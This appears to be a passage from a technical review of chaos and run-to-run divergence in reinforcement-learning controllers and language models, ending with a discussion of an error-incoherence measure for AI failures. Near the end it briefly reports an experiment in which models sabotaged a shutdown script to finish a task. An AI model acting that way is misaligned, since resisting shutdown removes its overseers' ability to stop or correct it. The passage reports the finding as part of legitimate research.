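Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the test to trained controllers. They used seven simulated tasks: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up and then balancing it, getting a two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, and getting a "cheetah" with one front leg and one back leg to run. For each task, they trained three controllers with each of three learning algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3), for a total of 63. They also included a baseline controller that did nothing.

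The simulated worlds were deterministic. For each controller, the researchers took 20 starting states, displaced each state variable by 10⁻⁴, and ran the system for 1,000 steps, rescaling the displacement every ten steps. They chose 10⁻⁴ because they considered it small enough to be trivial but large enough to avoid rounding errors.

All three algorithms produced chaos in all four walker and cheetah tasks, even when the walker only had to stand. In the three simpler tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so neighbouring runs converged, while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. In one demonstration, a SAC controller made the walker walk from starting positions that differed only by a 0.0005-degree tilt of the torso. The runs had clearly separated after about 50 steps, and their total rewards were quite different. The runs involved no random draws, so fixing a seed would not have prevented this.

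The baseline had an exponent of zero in every task, so a small displacement neither grew nor died away exponentially. For example, a limp walker that starts a millimetre further along the floor ends up a millimetre further along. The chaos therefore came from the closed loop with an active controller. But the limp walker doesn't walk, so the baseline doesn't show whether chaos is unavoidable in walking.

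### Chaotic states with a steady reward

A controller's movements can be chaotic while its performance is not. Young and Pugeault measured a separate exponent for the reward, the score that a controller earns at each step, by tracking how fast the rewards of two neighbouring runs drifted apart. With Dreamer V3 in the three simple tasks, the exponent was positive for the states and negative for the reward. On the balancing task, the cart and pole kept moving irregularly instead of coming to rest, so the pole's exact angle could not be predicted a minute ahead. But the pole stayed upright, and the reward stayed high.

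The reward was also chaotic in the walker and cheetah tasks. When the researchers displaced one SAC walker in a fixed direction by varying amounts, its total reward jumped up and down, and some runs scored far below a good average. A high average score can therefore hide bad runs that start almost exactly where good ones do.

Neither exponent measures harm directly. A robot rewarded for walking speed may earn a steady reward while occasionally kicking a bystander, if the designers left bystanders out of the reward. A tester who cares about falls or collisions also has to record those in the paired runs.

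### Training the chaos out

Young and Pugeault also tried to reduce the exponent during training. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and trains its controller on futures that the model generates at random. Young and Pugeault had the model generate three futures from the same point and added a penalty for how much these differed, so that training favoured actions with more predictable consequences. The results below are averages over three trained controllers, and the highest possible reward is 1,000.

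| Task | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Balance pole | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Swing pole up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
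| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

The exponent fell in six tasks and rose in one, but only the point mass became stable. The reward fell most in the cheetah task, by about 8 per cent. It rose in four tasks, although with three controllers per task some of these differences may be due to chance.

The prediction horizon is the number of steps a small displacement takes to grow to a size of 1. For the walking robot, the penalty lowered the growth rate from 0.1614 to 0.1405 per step, which lengthened the horizon for a displacement of 10⁻⁴ from about 57 steps to about 66. For the standing walker, the horizon rose from about 55 steps to 141.

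A later method by the same researchers did much better. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) traces the chaos to rewards that leave parts of the state unconstrained. The reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. The arms and legs can move in any way that keeps those three right, so training doesn't encourage the controller to correct a small difference in a knee.

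Their remedy starts with a controller that already performs well. They run it from 128 starting states and keep the run with the highest reward as a reference. They then continue training the controller with a new reward, which is close to 1 when the machine's next observation is near the next point of the reference run and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The new reward covers every variable the controller can observe and replaces the original reward.

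For controllers trained with SAC, the exponents fell by factors of between 8 and 56 in six walker and humanoid tasks. In the humanoid walking task, the exponent dropped from 0.1918 to 0.0034, which lengthens the horizon from 48 steps to about 2,700, well beyond the 1,000-step test. The reward rose slightly, from 919.6 to 939.7, so walking evidently doesn't require strong chaos. All the exponents stayed just above zero, which is the lowest value they could reach because a robot that can't observe its position along the track can't correct a shift along it.

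The results for PPO, another learning algorithm, were much weaker. Young and Pugeault describe the reduction as roughly tenfold for both algorithms, but their PPO figures show reductions of 23 to 69 per cent in five tasks and a small increase in the sixth. PPO also failed to learn the humanoid tasks. Its walking controller earned a reward of 27.6, compared with 919.6 for SAC, yet its exponent was 0.0117, compared with 0.1918 for SAC. The lower exponent therefore doesn't indicate a better controller here. A humanoid that can't stay on its feet probably has little motion left to diverge.

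Some trained agents do not need this treatment. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents with an internal memory that solve mazes and play simple video games. They ran pairs of nearly identical copies for 1,000 steps, counting both the environment and the agent's memory as part of the state. Once the agents had adapted to a task, the copies converged, and disturbed agents soon returned to the same repeating cycle. Untrained networks had positive exponents, meaning that nearly identical copies moved apart.

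Unlike walking, these tasks restart whenever an agent finishes an episode. The environment returns to its starting state, which removes any difference in the agent's position. Li and colleagues suggest that this regular reset helps to pull the memory into a cycle. Their result shows that training can produce a stable loop, but not what the same kind of agent would do in a task that never restarts.

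### Random noise in a closed loop

The experiments so far displaced the machine once. An agent that randomises its actions gets a new small displacement at every step, and the loop shrinks or magnifies each one. The simplest case has a single variable x, the deviation from a target. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial by Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), explains how the policy enters such a loop. If the machine alone turns x into 1.1x and the policy's action subtracts 0.2x, the closed loop multiplies the deviation by 0.9. With noise, the rule becomes

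x → ax + noise,

where a is 0.9 with this policy and 1.1 without it. Let the noise be an independent random number at each step with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. If v is the variance of x, the next variance is a²v + 0.01. Starting from x = 0, the standard deviation of x develops as follows.

| Loop | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
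| a = 1 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| a = 1.1 | 0.52 | 26 | 3,000 |

For a = 0.9, the variance v settles where v = 0.81v + 0.01, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1/√0.19, or about 0.23. Noise enters at every step, but the effect of each draw then shrinks, so after 50 steps the first ten draws account for about 0.02 per cent of the variance. For a = 1.1, they account for 85 per cent, because the effect of each draw grows at every later step.

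Halving the noise halves the final spread in the loop where a is 0.9. In the loop where a is 1.1, the spread still reaches any given size, but about seven steps later. Even without noise, a starting error of 0.001 in that loop grows to 0.12 after 50 steps and to 14 after 100.

The loop with a = 1.1 is unstable but not chaotic, because x grows without limit instead of staying within a bounded range. In a chaotic loop, the effect of small noise grows similarly at first, then levels off once it is as large as the range in which the system moves. In both cases, the danger depends at least as much on how strongly the loop amplifies noise as on the amount of randomness.

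The exponent is a less reliable guide to how well a controller copes with larger noise. Young and Pugeault added random errors to every observation in six of their tasks. Controllers trained with the penalty earned more reward than the ordinary Dreamer V3 in four tasks and about the same in the other two. They did better at swinging up the pole, even though the penalty had raised the exponent there, but no better with the standing walker, where the exponent had fallen by more than half. One likely reason is that an exponent describes the growth of very small differences, whereas the added errors had standard deviations of up to 1.

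### Whether chaos rules out a safety guarantee

Young and Pugeault conclude from the unpredictability of chaotic control systems that "safe and reliable behaviour cannot be guaranteed". Nobody can guarantee the exact position of a chaotic robot's knee after 500 steps, but a safety guarantee usually concerns a region that the machine must not leave, such as the set of postures from which it doesn't fall. A chaotic system can stay in such a region forever.

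A well-studied mathematical model of walking does this. It has two stiff legs, a hinge for a hip and no motor, and it walks down a gentle slope under its own weight. *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking* (Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues, 2014) describes how its gait changes with the slope. On the gentlest slopes, every step is the same. At 0.016 radians, the model alternates between two kinds of step, and at 0.0178 it cycles through four, much as May's insect population did. At 0.019, about 1.1 degrees, the gait is chaotic, so the steps never repeat exactly, but the model keeps walking.

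On a slightly steeper slope, the model falls. As the slope increases, the states that the chaotic gait visits spread out until they touch the edge of the set of states from which the model can keep walking. Obayashi and colleagues found that this happens at a slope of about 0.01903. The exponent would not have given a clear warning, because it measures how fast neighbouring runs separate, not how close they are to the edge. The set of safe states is also very thin, so a small push could topple the model even on slopes where it would walk forever if undisturbed.

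A motor gives a walker more freedom in how it steps. In *Viability, task switching, and fall avoidance of the simplest dynamic walker*, Patil, Dingwell and Cusumano (2022) calculated all the states from which a simple powered walker can avoid ever falling by choosing suitable push-offs. They point out that such a walker need not follow a regular gait. In principle, it could step at random indefinitely, provided every step ended in one of these states.

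Chaos can still cause falls. In one pair of runs from the same starting position, a simulated humanoid fell over under the original SAC controller but stayed upright under the version that Young and Pugeault had stabilised. Williams and Martin used their own simulated robot to test whether Lyapunov exponents predict falls in general. They gave it small random pushes under 30 combinations of gait and timing, for which the expected number of steps before a fall ranged from about 4 to more than 10¹⁵. None of 49 stability measures, including 24 Lyapunov exponents, predicted this number accurately by itself. A model that combined the 25 other measures did much better.

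A high exponent in one place can be a good sign. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (Nasir and Zenati, 2025) maps the exponent for each starting state, calculated over a fixed number of steps. High values beside an obstacle may mean that the policy steers neighbouring runs firmly away from it, perhaps to opposite sides. Runs may also all converge on a spot where the agent gets stuck, so convergence can be a bad sign.

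The same map provides a limited guarantee. If no exponent in a region exceeds σ, two runs that start there a distance d apart are at most d·e^(σT) apart after T steps. With σ = 0.1, two runs must start within 0.0135 of each other to be guaranteed to stay within 0.1 for 20 steps. For 200 steps, they must start within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too close for any sensor to confirm. Nasir and Zenati also estimate the exponents only at points on a grid, so a higher value between two points could break the bound. This kind of guarantee is useless over long periods when the machine is chaotic, because it depends on runs staying close together. A proof that the machine never leaves a safe region doesn't depend on that, so it can hold indefinitely, however quickly neighbouring runs separate inside the region.

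## Testing whether a language model behaves chaotically

A tester can tilt a simulated robot by 0.0005 degrees and watch the difference grow. Text cannot be changed by such a small amount, because two runs produce either the same next token or a different one. The Lyapunov exponent is defined using an initial difference that shrinks towards zero, so a tester has to work with the numbers a language model computes from the text. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its layers turn the embeddings into further lists called hidden states. Testers can change the numbers in these lists by tiny amounts.

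Another difficulty is that the context grows with every token, so the system never returns to an earlier state, as Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review of research in this area. Most answers also end after hundreds or thousands of tokens, whereas the exponent is a limit over infinitely many steps. Sampling adds noise as well.

Using the same random draws for both copies of the model controls for sampling noise, as it does for a robot with a stochastic policy. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, applies this method to two sequences that differ in a single token. Copies with the same input draw the same token, so they stay identical if no difference is injected. Any later difference must therefore come from the injected one.

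### Three systems built on the same model

Researchers have looked for chaos in several systems that use a language model. These systems differ mainly in what the model receives back after each step, so a result for one need not hold for another.

| System | What returns to the model's input | Random draws | What a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | One token, drawn at random | Yes | When paired runs with shared draws diverge |
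| Greedy decoding | The most probable token | No | When paired runs diverge |
| Soft-token loop | An average of all token embeddings, weighted by probability | No | A Lyapunov exponent |

Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "was" a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding feeds back the embedding of "is". A soft-token loop feeds back 0.6 times the embedding of "is" plus 0.4 times that of "was", a blend that corresponds to no word. If a small disturbance changes the probabilities to 0.59 and 0.41, greedy decoding still feeds back the same embedding, but the soft-token loop feeds back a slightly different blend, so small differences can pass from step to step. Some experimental reasoning methods use soft-token loops, while chatbots and agents normally feed back single tokens.

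### Greedy decoding: a hidden difference, then a jump

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tested greedy decoding in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One of their prompts asked for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They added random vectors about 0.0004 long to the prompt's embeddings and compared the resulting runs. They chose this length to exceed the model's 16-bit rounding errors without changing the first token of the answer.

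About 90 per cent of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first, both runs produced identical tokens, although their hidden states differed slightly. This difference could shrink, but at some later step it changed which token had the highest score. The runs then had different contexts, and the distance between their hidden states rose quickly before levelling off. Rounding errors produced the same pattern in the completions about Richard Feynman, which agreed for 102 tokens before differing on his birthplace.

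An exponential curve describes this pattern badly. Suppose two runs stay 0.001 apart for 200 tokens and are then 0.8 apart at the next token. Comparing the first and last distances gives a growth rate of ln(800)/201, or 0.033 per token. If the tester includes another 200 tokens at a distance of 0.8, the rate falls to 0.017. The result depends mainly on when the tester stops measuring. In the map x → 4x(1 − x), by contrast, any long stretch in which the two runs stay close together gives a rate of about ln 2 per step.

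Jaca and colleagues found that exponential curves generally fitted their data poorly. They therefore also used the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated before two runs differ. Short times across many pairs of runs indicate a sensitive model. The measure doesn't assume a particular form of growth, and a tester can read it directly from the text.

The researchers also used a separate model to convert each sentence of the answers into a vector representing its meaning. The distance between these vectors grew more gradually than the distance between hidden states. The first token that differs may change only the wording, and it can take several more sentences for the content of the two answers to diverge.

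### Which parts of the model amplify a difference

Jaca and colleagues calculated how strongly each part of the model stretches or shrinks small changes in its input. Attention, which lets the model use information from earlier tokens, stretched some changes in every layer. So did the feed-forward blocks, which process each token's hidden state separately.

Attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Averaging cannot enlarge a change in that information, apart from a fixed rescaling. But the weights also depend on the hidden states, so a small change can shift attention from one earlier token to another. This effect is nonlinear, and Jaca and colleagues consider it central to the amplification.

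Normalisation counteracts the stretching by rescaling each hidden state to a standard size. If a block doubles the size of a state, the next normalisation halves the difference that enters the following block. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, so they carry a difference past the normalisation. In the full model, a small disturbance grew in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. The researchers found similar results when they repeated this layer analysis on Phi-4-mini, but they compared whole runs only in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

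Attention is also the only route by which a disturbance in the prompt can reach later tokens. To test its role, Jaca and colleagues restricted the model to the most recent *w* tokens:

- With *w* = 1, no disturbance could spread and the runs never diverged.
- With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately, because the disturbed tokens made up most of what the model could see.
- With medium windows, they never diverged. Identical new tokens filled the window, and the disturbed prompt dropped out of it before any token changed.
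- With large windows that still included the prompt, they diverged again, but later.

An agent usually keeps its instructions and early tool results in its context, so a small difference in them can have no visible effect for a long time and then change a token.

### A loop with a measurable exponent

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied soft-token loops in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector x. It calculates the probability of every possible next token, averages the token embeddings with these probabilities as weights, and replaces x with the average. Each step is therefore

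x → F(x) = Σₜ pₜ(x)·eₜ,

where eₜ is the embedding of token t and pₜ(x) is its probability at temperature T. Because the prompt stays fixed and the loop holds only one vector, the same rule applies at every step, as in May's insect equation. The smallest model has 896 variables instead of one, but a tester can still displace a second copy slightly and use Benettin's method.

Jones varied the temperature and the steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states in a middle layer. A loop counted as chaotic if its exponent over 300 steps exceeded 0.001 and it had no repeating cycle of up to 32 steps. In one map of 262,144 combinations of settings for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30 per cent were chaotic by this test. Between the chaotic settings were periodic windows, ranges in which the loop repeats a fixed text such as "is it is it". A small change in one setting can therefore switch both the mathematical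 map and the text it produces between order and chaos.

Changing the temperature alone, without steering, produced chaos in eleven of fourteen models. Chaos also occurred in larger models. With steering, Llama-3.3-70B was chaotic in 21 per cent of the combinations of settings tested, although Qwen2.5-72B was chaotic only in a narrow band. Without steering, the largest exponents in the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were between 0.30 and 0.88 per step. At those rates, a difference of 10⁻⁶ takes 15 to 50 steps to grow to about 1.

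Some of the chaos was temporary. Jones ran 192 chaotic loops from the Qwen2.5-0.5B map for 100,000 steps each, and 49 settled into a cycle. Computer-assisted proofs establish that three of the periodic cycles exist and attract nearby states, but no such proof establishes that any of the chaotic loops would stay chaotic for ever.

### Why the loop is most sensitive at moderate temperatures

For a model that uses the same embeddings to read and to choose tokens, Jones writes the derivative of the loop as a product of three factors:

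DF = (1/T) · Σₚ · J.

The derivative DF describes how a tiny change in x affects the next x. J describes how far the network's final hidden state moves when x moves. Σₚ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities. It is large when several tokens with very different embeddings have substantial probabilities, because a small change in their scores then moves the average embedding a long way. The factor 1/T appears because the software divides every score by the temperature, T.

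A toy model with two tokens, whose embeddings are the single numbers 0 and 1, shows how the factors interact. If the leading token has probability p, then Σₚ is p(1 − p), the same factor that determines how much rounding changes a token's probability. The table assumes that the leading token's score is 1 higher than the other's. Differences grow when the product exceeds 1, and the last column gives the value of J above which this happens.

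| Temperature | Probability of leading token | Σₚ/T | J needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.025 | 40 |

At low temperatures one token has nearly all the probability, and at high temperatures the factor 1/T is small, so differences grow most easily at temperatures in between. In four of Jones's long sweeps without steering, the chaotic temperatures lay between about 0.6 and 1.9.

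The toy model also shows why greedy decoding has no useful exponent. As the temperature falls towards zero, Σₚ/T grows without limit if the two scores are equal, because it is then 0.25/T, and falls to zero if they differ. In the limit, a small disturbance therefore has no effect on the next input unless it changes which of the two tokens scores higher, in which case the input jumps. Jaca and colleagues observed the same flat stretches and jumps in real text.

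A loop can amplify small differences at single steps without being chaotic. In one of Jones's periodic loops, which repeats every eight steps, each step stretched differences in some direction by a factor of 1.2 to 21. Yet every small difference had shrunk by the end of the full cycle, because later steps shrank differences in the directions that earlier steps had stretched. So the finding that attention and feed-forward blocks can stretch differences in every layer doesn't show that a complete run is chaotic.

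### When rounding changes the loop's text

Rounding errors should grow in chaotic loops and stay small in periodic ones. Jones tested this by running 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of the 0.5-billion-parameter model twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the loops were grouped into batches, which slightly alters the rounding. The text (the most probable token at each step) eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. When the batch shapes were identical, every pair of runs matched exactly.

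The exponents also predicted roughly when the runs would separate. With an exponent of 0.3 per step, for example, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 107 steps to grow to 0.01. Across the chaotic loops, the median ratio of measured to predicted separation time was 0.91. This is good evidence that the exponent measures a real property of these loops, not just an artifact of the calculation.

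The contrast depends on the high precision. In the less precise BF16 format, nearly all the loops separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones, so a tester using only BF16 could not have told the two kinds apart by whether their runs stayed together.

A loop can also be chaotic even when its text looks periodic. In one case, the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token cycle throughout 2,000 steps, but the underlying probabilities never repeated and the exponent was 0.091 per step.

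These loops differ from ordinary text generation because their input is a fixed prompt followed by one blended vector, whereas a chatbot's input is a growing sequence of definite tokens. Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic in the same sense. A longer memory wouldn't necessarily remove the chaos, since Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at more temperatures when its input included its last 8 or 16 soft tokens instead of only one. However, the longer-memory version still used continuous feedback, unlike ordinary text generation.

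Jones also tested whether chaotic soft-token loops were linked to less accurate ordinary answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose soft-token loops were chaotic, but the gap disappeared after Jones controlled for problem difficulty. A chaotic soft-token loop is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect worse answers from the same model in normal use.

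### Whether "chaos" is the right word

Farid's review lists the Lyapunov exponent of text generation as unmeasured, but its table of evidence classifies the "divergence of nearby generations" as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. The two entries are compatible because Jaca and colleagues measured when greedy runs diverge but did not obtain a reliable overall exponent, and Jones measured exponents in a different system.

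Other published estimates appear to differ even in sign. Horváth (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, swapped two words in each of 1,000 prompts and had nine small models generate 1,000 tokens at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Horváth's "Lyapunov-like" measure was negative, with averages between −0.24 and −1.95 for the six models in the main results. Vera Zúñiga reports positive exponents for trained models, but the four studies measured different things.

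| Study | System | Initial difference | Estimated growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaca and colleagues | Greedy decoding | Tiny change to prompt embeddings | Negative while tokens agree, positive at the jump |
| Jones | Soft-token loop | Tiny change to the vector fed back | Positive in chaotic loops, negative in periodic ones |
| Horváth | Greedy decoding and sampling | Two words swapped | Negative |
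| Vera Zúñiga | Ring of tokens that the model repeatedly rewrites | One token changed | Positive after early training |

The distance between hidden states first fell and then fluctuated around a level well above zero, so Horváth's negative values do not mean that the runs became identical. The measure subtracts an estimated noise term from each new distance before calculating the growth. For Qwen2.5-3B at medium temperatures, the average noise term was 0.47 and the long-run distance between runs from different prompts was 0.70. Two runs that stayed exactly 0.70 apart would therefore get a negative score of ln((0.70 − 0.47)/0.70), or about −1.1. Horváth warns that the measure is not a rigorous exponent and that the result depends partly on how it is calculated.

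Vera Zúñiga's positive exponents also depend on the test, in which the model repeatedly replaces each token in a ring using only a window of tokens on either side. The exponent for Pythia-410m rose from −0.02 early in training to 0.19 at step 1,000, so it does depend partly on what the model has learned. But changing the window's width and the temperature moved the exponent between 0.12 and 0.80, while ten different models under the same settings differed by only about 0.05. In ordinary generation, the model never rewrites an earlier token, and a changed token remained in the text in all 96 trials, so the way a change spreads around the ring has no direct counterpart in normal use.

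The strict definition of the exponent gives little support for calling greedy decoding chaotic, because it shrinks the initial difference to zero before lengthening the run. In a run of 1,000 tokens without an exact tie, the smallest gap between the top two scores is above zero. A small enough disturbance never closes that gap, so no token changes. The strict exponent then describes only the hidden stage of the divergence, where Jaca and colleagues found negative growth rates.

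Jaca and colleagues interpret the jumps as sensitivity in a system with discrete outputs. They also found that the hidden states stay within bounds and recur in patterns similar to those of known chaotic systems. These observations are consistent with chaos, but a threshold can also produce jumps in a system that isn't chaotic. For example, rounding to the nearest whole number turns 0.4999 into 0 and 0.5001 into 1.

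The evidence shows that greedy decoding can be highly sensitive to small differences, but it doesn't establish chaos in the strict sense. The distinction matters little to an operator, because rounding errors on real servers do not shrink to zero.

### What a tester can measure now

A tester can measure when runs diverge and whether they end in the same action or answer without deciding whether to call the model chaotic. The tester first runs the model twice without disturbing it, using either greedy decoding or the same random number for each corresponding choice. The two texts should match exactly. If they don't, rounding or some other hidden difference is already affecting the runs, and the tester has to remove it or measure its effect separately.

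Next, the tester makes a small change to the input that should not affect the decision. For the refund agent, this could mean replacing a word in the customer's message with a synonym or swapping the order of two facts. With an open-weight model, it could also mean changing the embeddings very slightly. For each pair of original and changed inputs, the tester records the position of the first generated token that differs. The tester counts pairs that finish without diverging separately, because treating their last token as a point of divergence would make the agent look more sensitive than it is.

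Finally, the tester compares the outcomes, which for the refund agent are the tools it called, the amount it paid and the final state of the order database. Suppose that 20 of 200 disturbed pairs produce identical text, 170 differ only in wording and 10 pay different amounts. The text then differs in 90 per cent of the pairs but the payment in only 5 per cent, a distinction that the first-divergence time alone would not show.

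For a sampled agent, the tester also needs a baseline from undisturbed pairs with independent random draws. If 5 per cent of those pairs pay different amounts too, the small disturbance changes payments about as often as fresh draws do. If the baseline is 20 per cent, the disturbance has a much weaker effect than fresh draws. Vera Zúñiga uses the same comparison, dividing the difference that remains between paired sequences by the difference between sequences with independent draws.

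Jones's tests on school mathematics problems show that answers may rarely change. Changing the batch size altered 2.3 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 256 problems under ordinary greedy decoding. In three reasoning models that sampled their tokens, it altered between 10 and 22 per cent of answers, but none on the 477 problems that both runs completed within their length limits.

Testers should therefore report unfinished runs separately. They should also be cautious about applying the low rates to agents, because none of these problems involved tools or a changing environment. Different chains of reasoning can reach the one correct answer to a mathematics problem. An agent deciding between a refund and a referral to a human may have two defensible choices, so a small difference early in the run could more easily change what it does.

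## Judging whether an agent's errors are scattered or consistent

Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong amount in 20 per cent of runs. Its errors could be consistent, with the same fifth of requests failing every time, or scattered, with every request failing about one run in five. An operator who runs each request only once can't distinguish these cases, because about a fifth of the requests will fail either way.

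### Splitting error into bias and variance

Bias is the part of an agent's error that recurs in every run of a task, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Calculating them requires a scoring rule. Let y be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, let the error of a run be (1 − y)², and let ȳ be the average of y over many runs of one task. Then

average of (1 − y)² = (1 − ȳ)² + average of (y − ȳ)².

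The left side is the error, and the terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance / error.

For a set of tasks, one adds up the variances and divides by the sum of the errors.

| Agent and task | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent agent, the task it fails | 1 | 0 | 1 |
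| Consistent agent, each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistent agent, average | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Scattered agent, every task | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

The consistent agent has an error incoherence of 0, and the scattered agent has one of 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. Under this rule, the ratio is the probability that an independent repeat of a failed run succeeds.

Other rules give different values. A logarithmic rule penalises a run by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Under this rule, the scattered agent scores almost exactly 1 if each run gives a single answer. This is because the rule effectively treats the agent's most common answer as its typical behaviour. For the scattered agent that answer is right, so all its error counts as variance.

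Small samples also make errors look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, the squared rule would give the scattered agent about 0.64 instead of 0.8, and with 30 runs about 0.77. Multiplying the measured variance by R/(R − 1), where R is the number of runs, corrects this.

### What tests of 2025 models found

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues used the measure to study how highly capable AI is likely to fail. It might steadily pursue a goal nobody intended, which would appear as bias, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal, which would appear as variance. In the summer of 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models.

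The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The researchers ran each task at least 30 times. They used the logarithmic rule for multiple-choice questions and the squared rule for software, applying it to each test a repair had to pass. For GPQA and MMLU they also varied the example questions in the prompt, so the variance there includes more than sampling noise.

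Their most robust finding is that error incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning. This held when they compared questions, but harder questions take longer, so they also split the runs of each question at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. On SWE-bench, error incoherence also rose with the number of actions. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

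Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, their error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy. Error incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models.

Averaging several runs, known as ensembling, reduced the scatter. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If the scattered agent averaged five answers, its variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.032 and its squared bias would remain 0.04, so its error incoherence would drop from 0.8 to 0.44.

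In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser moves in small steps towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional valley that curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. Each transformer learned to predict the next step, then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As the transformers increased in size, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

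This experiment instead measures variance as the spread of end points across different starting points. The transformers used greedy decoding, so repeating a run from the same starting point would normally give the same end point. A large spread shows that the transformer often misses the target in different directions, but not that it behaves differently when given the same situation twice.

### Does the ratio measure incoherence?

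People usually call an agent incoherent if it contradicts itself or keeps changing its aims. Error incoherence excludes successful runs and doesn't measure how often the agent fails. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) showed how far this measure can differ from the ordinary meaning of incoherence. They invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original code.

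| How the nine answers were divided | Error incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four right, three for one wrong option and two for the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |
| One right, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

The measure of incoherence in *The Hot Mess of AI* gives a higher score to a model that is right eight times in nine than to one that spreads its answers evenly. This is a valid objection to the measure's name, and the researchers have largely accepted it. The paper's earlier abstract reported that the longer models reason, "the more incoherent they become". The revised abstract changes this to "the more incoherent their failures become" and calls the measure "error-incoherence". The researchers also conceded to critics that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligent systems.

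Graham and colleagues measured how much models contradict themselves. They asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The average was equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions per question, where 1 means no contradiction. A version of GPT-4.1 that had received extra training on insecure code averaged about 2.4. These results don't test the finding about long runs, because the models answered single questions without tools, and most of those that can reason at length had that feature switched off.

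Some variation in an agent's behaviour comes from ambiguous instructions. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. The sabotage largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority. An evaluator who sees scattered errors should first check whether the instruction has two reasonable readings.

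A forum post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests other possible causes and ways to tell them apart, but gives no data. If repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision fixes the error, the agent had probably lost track of it. If giving the agent a way to ask for more information fixes the error, the agent had failed to look for that information. Errors that survive both changes may come from the agent's values.

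### When a falling bias raises the ratio

Error incoherence, the share of an agent's error that comes from variance, can rise even when the variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.06, while a larger model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03. The larger model has half the variance and a total error of 0.04 instead of 0.15, but its error incoherence is 0.75 instead of 0.4.

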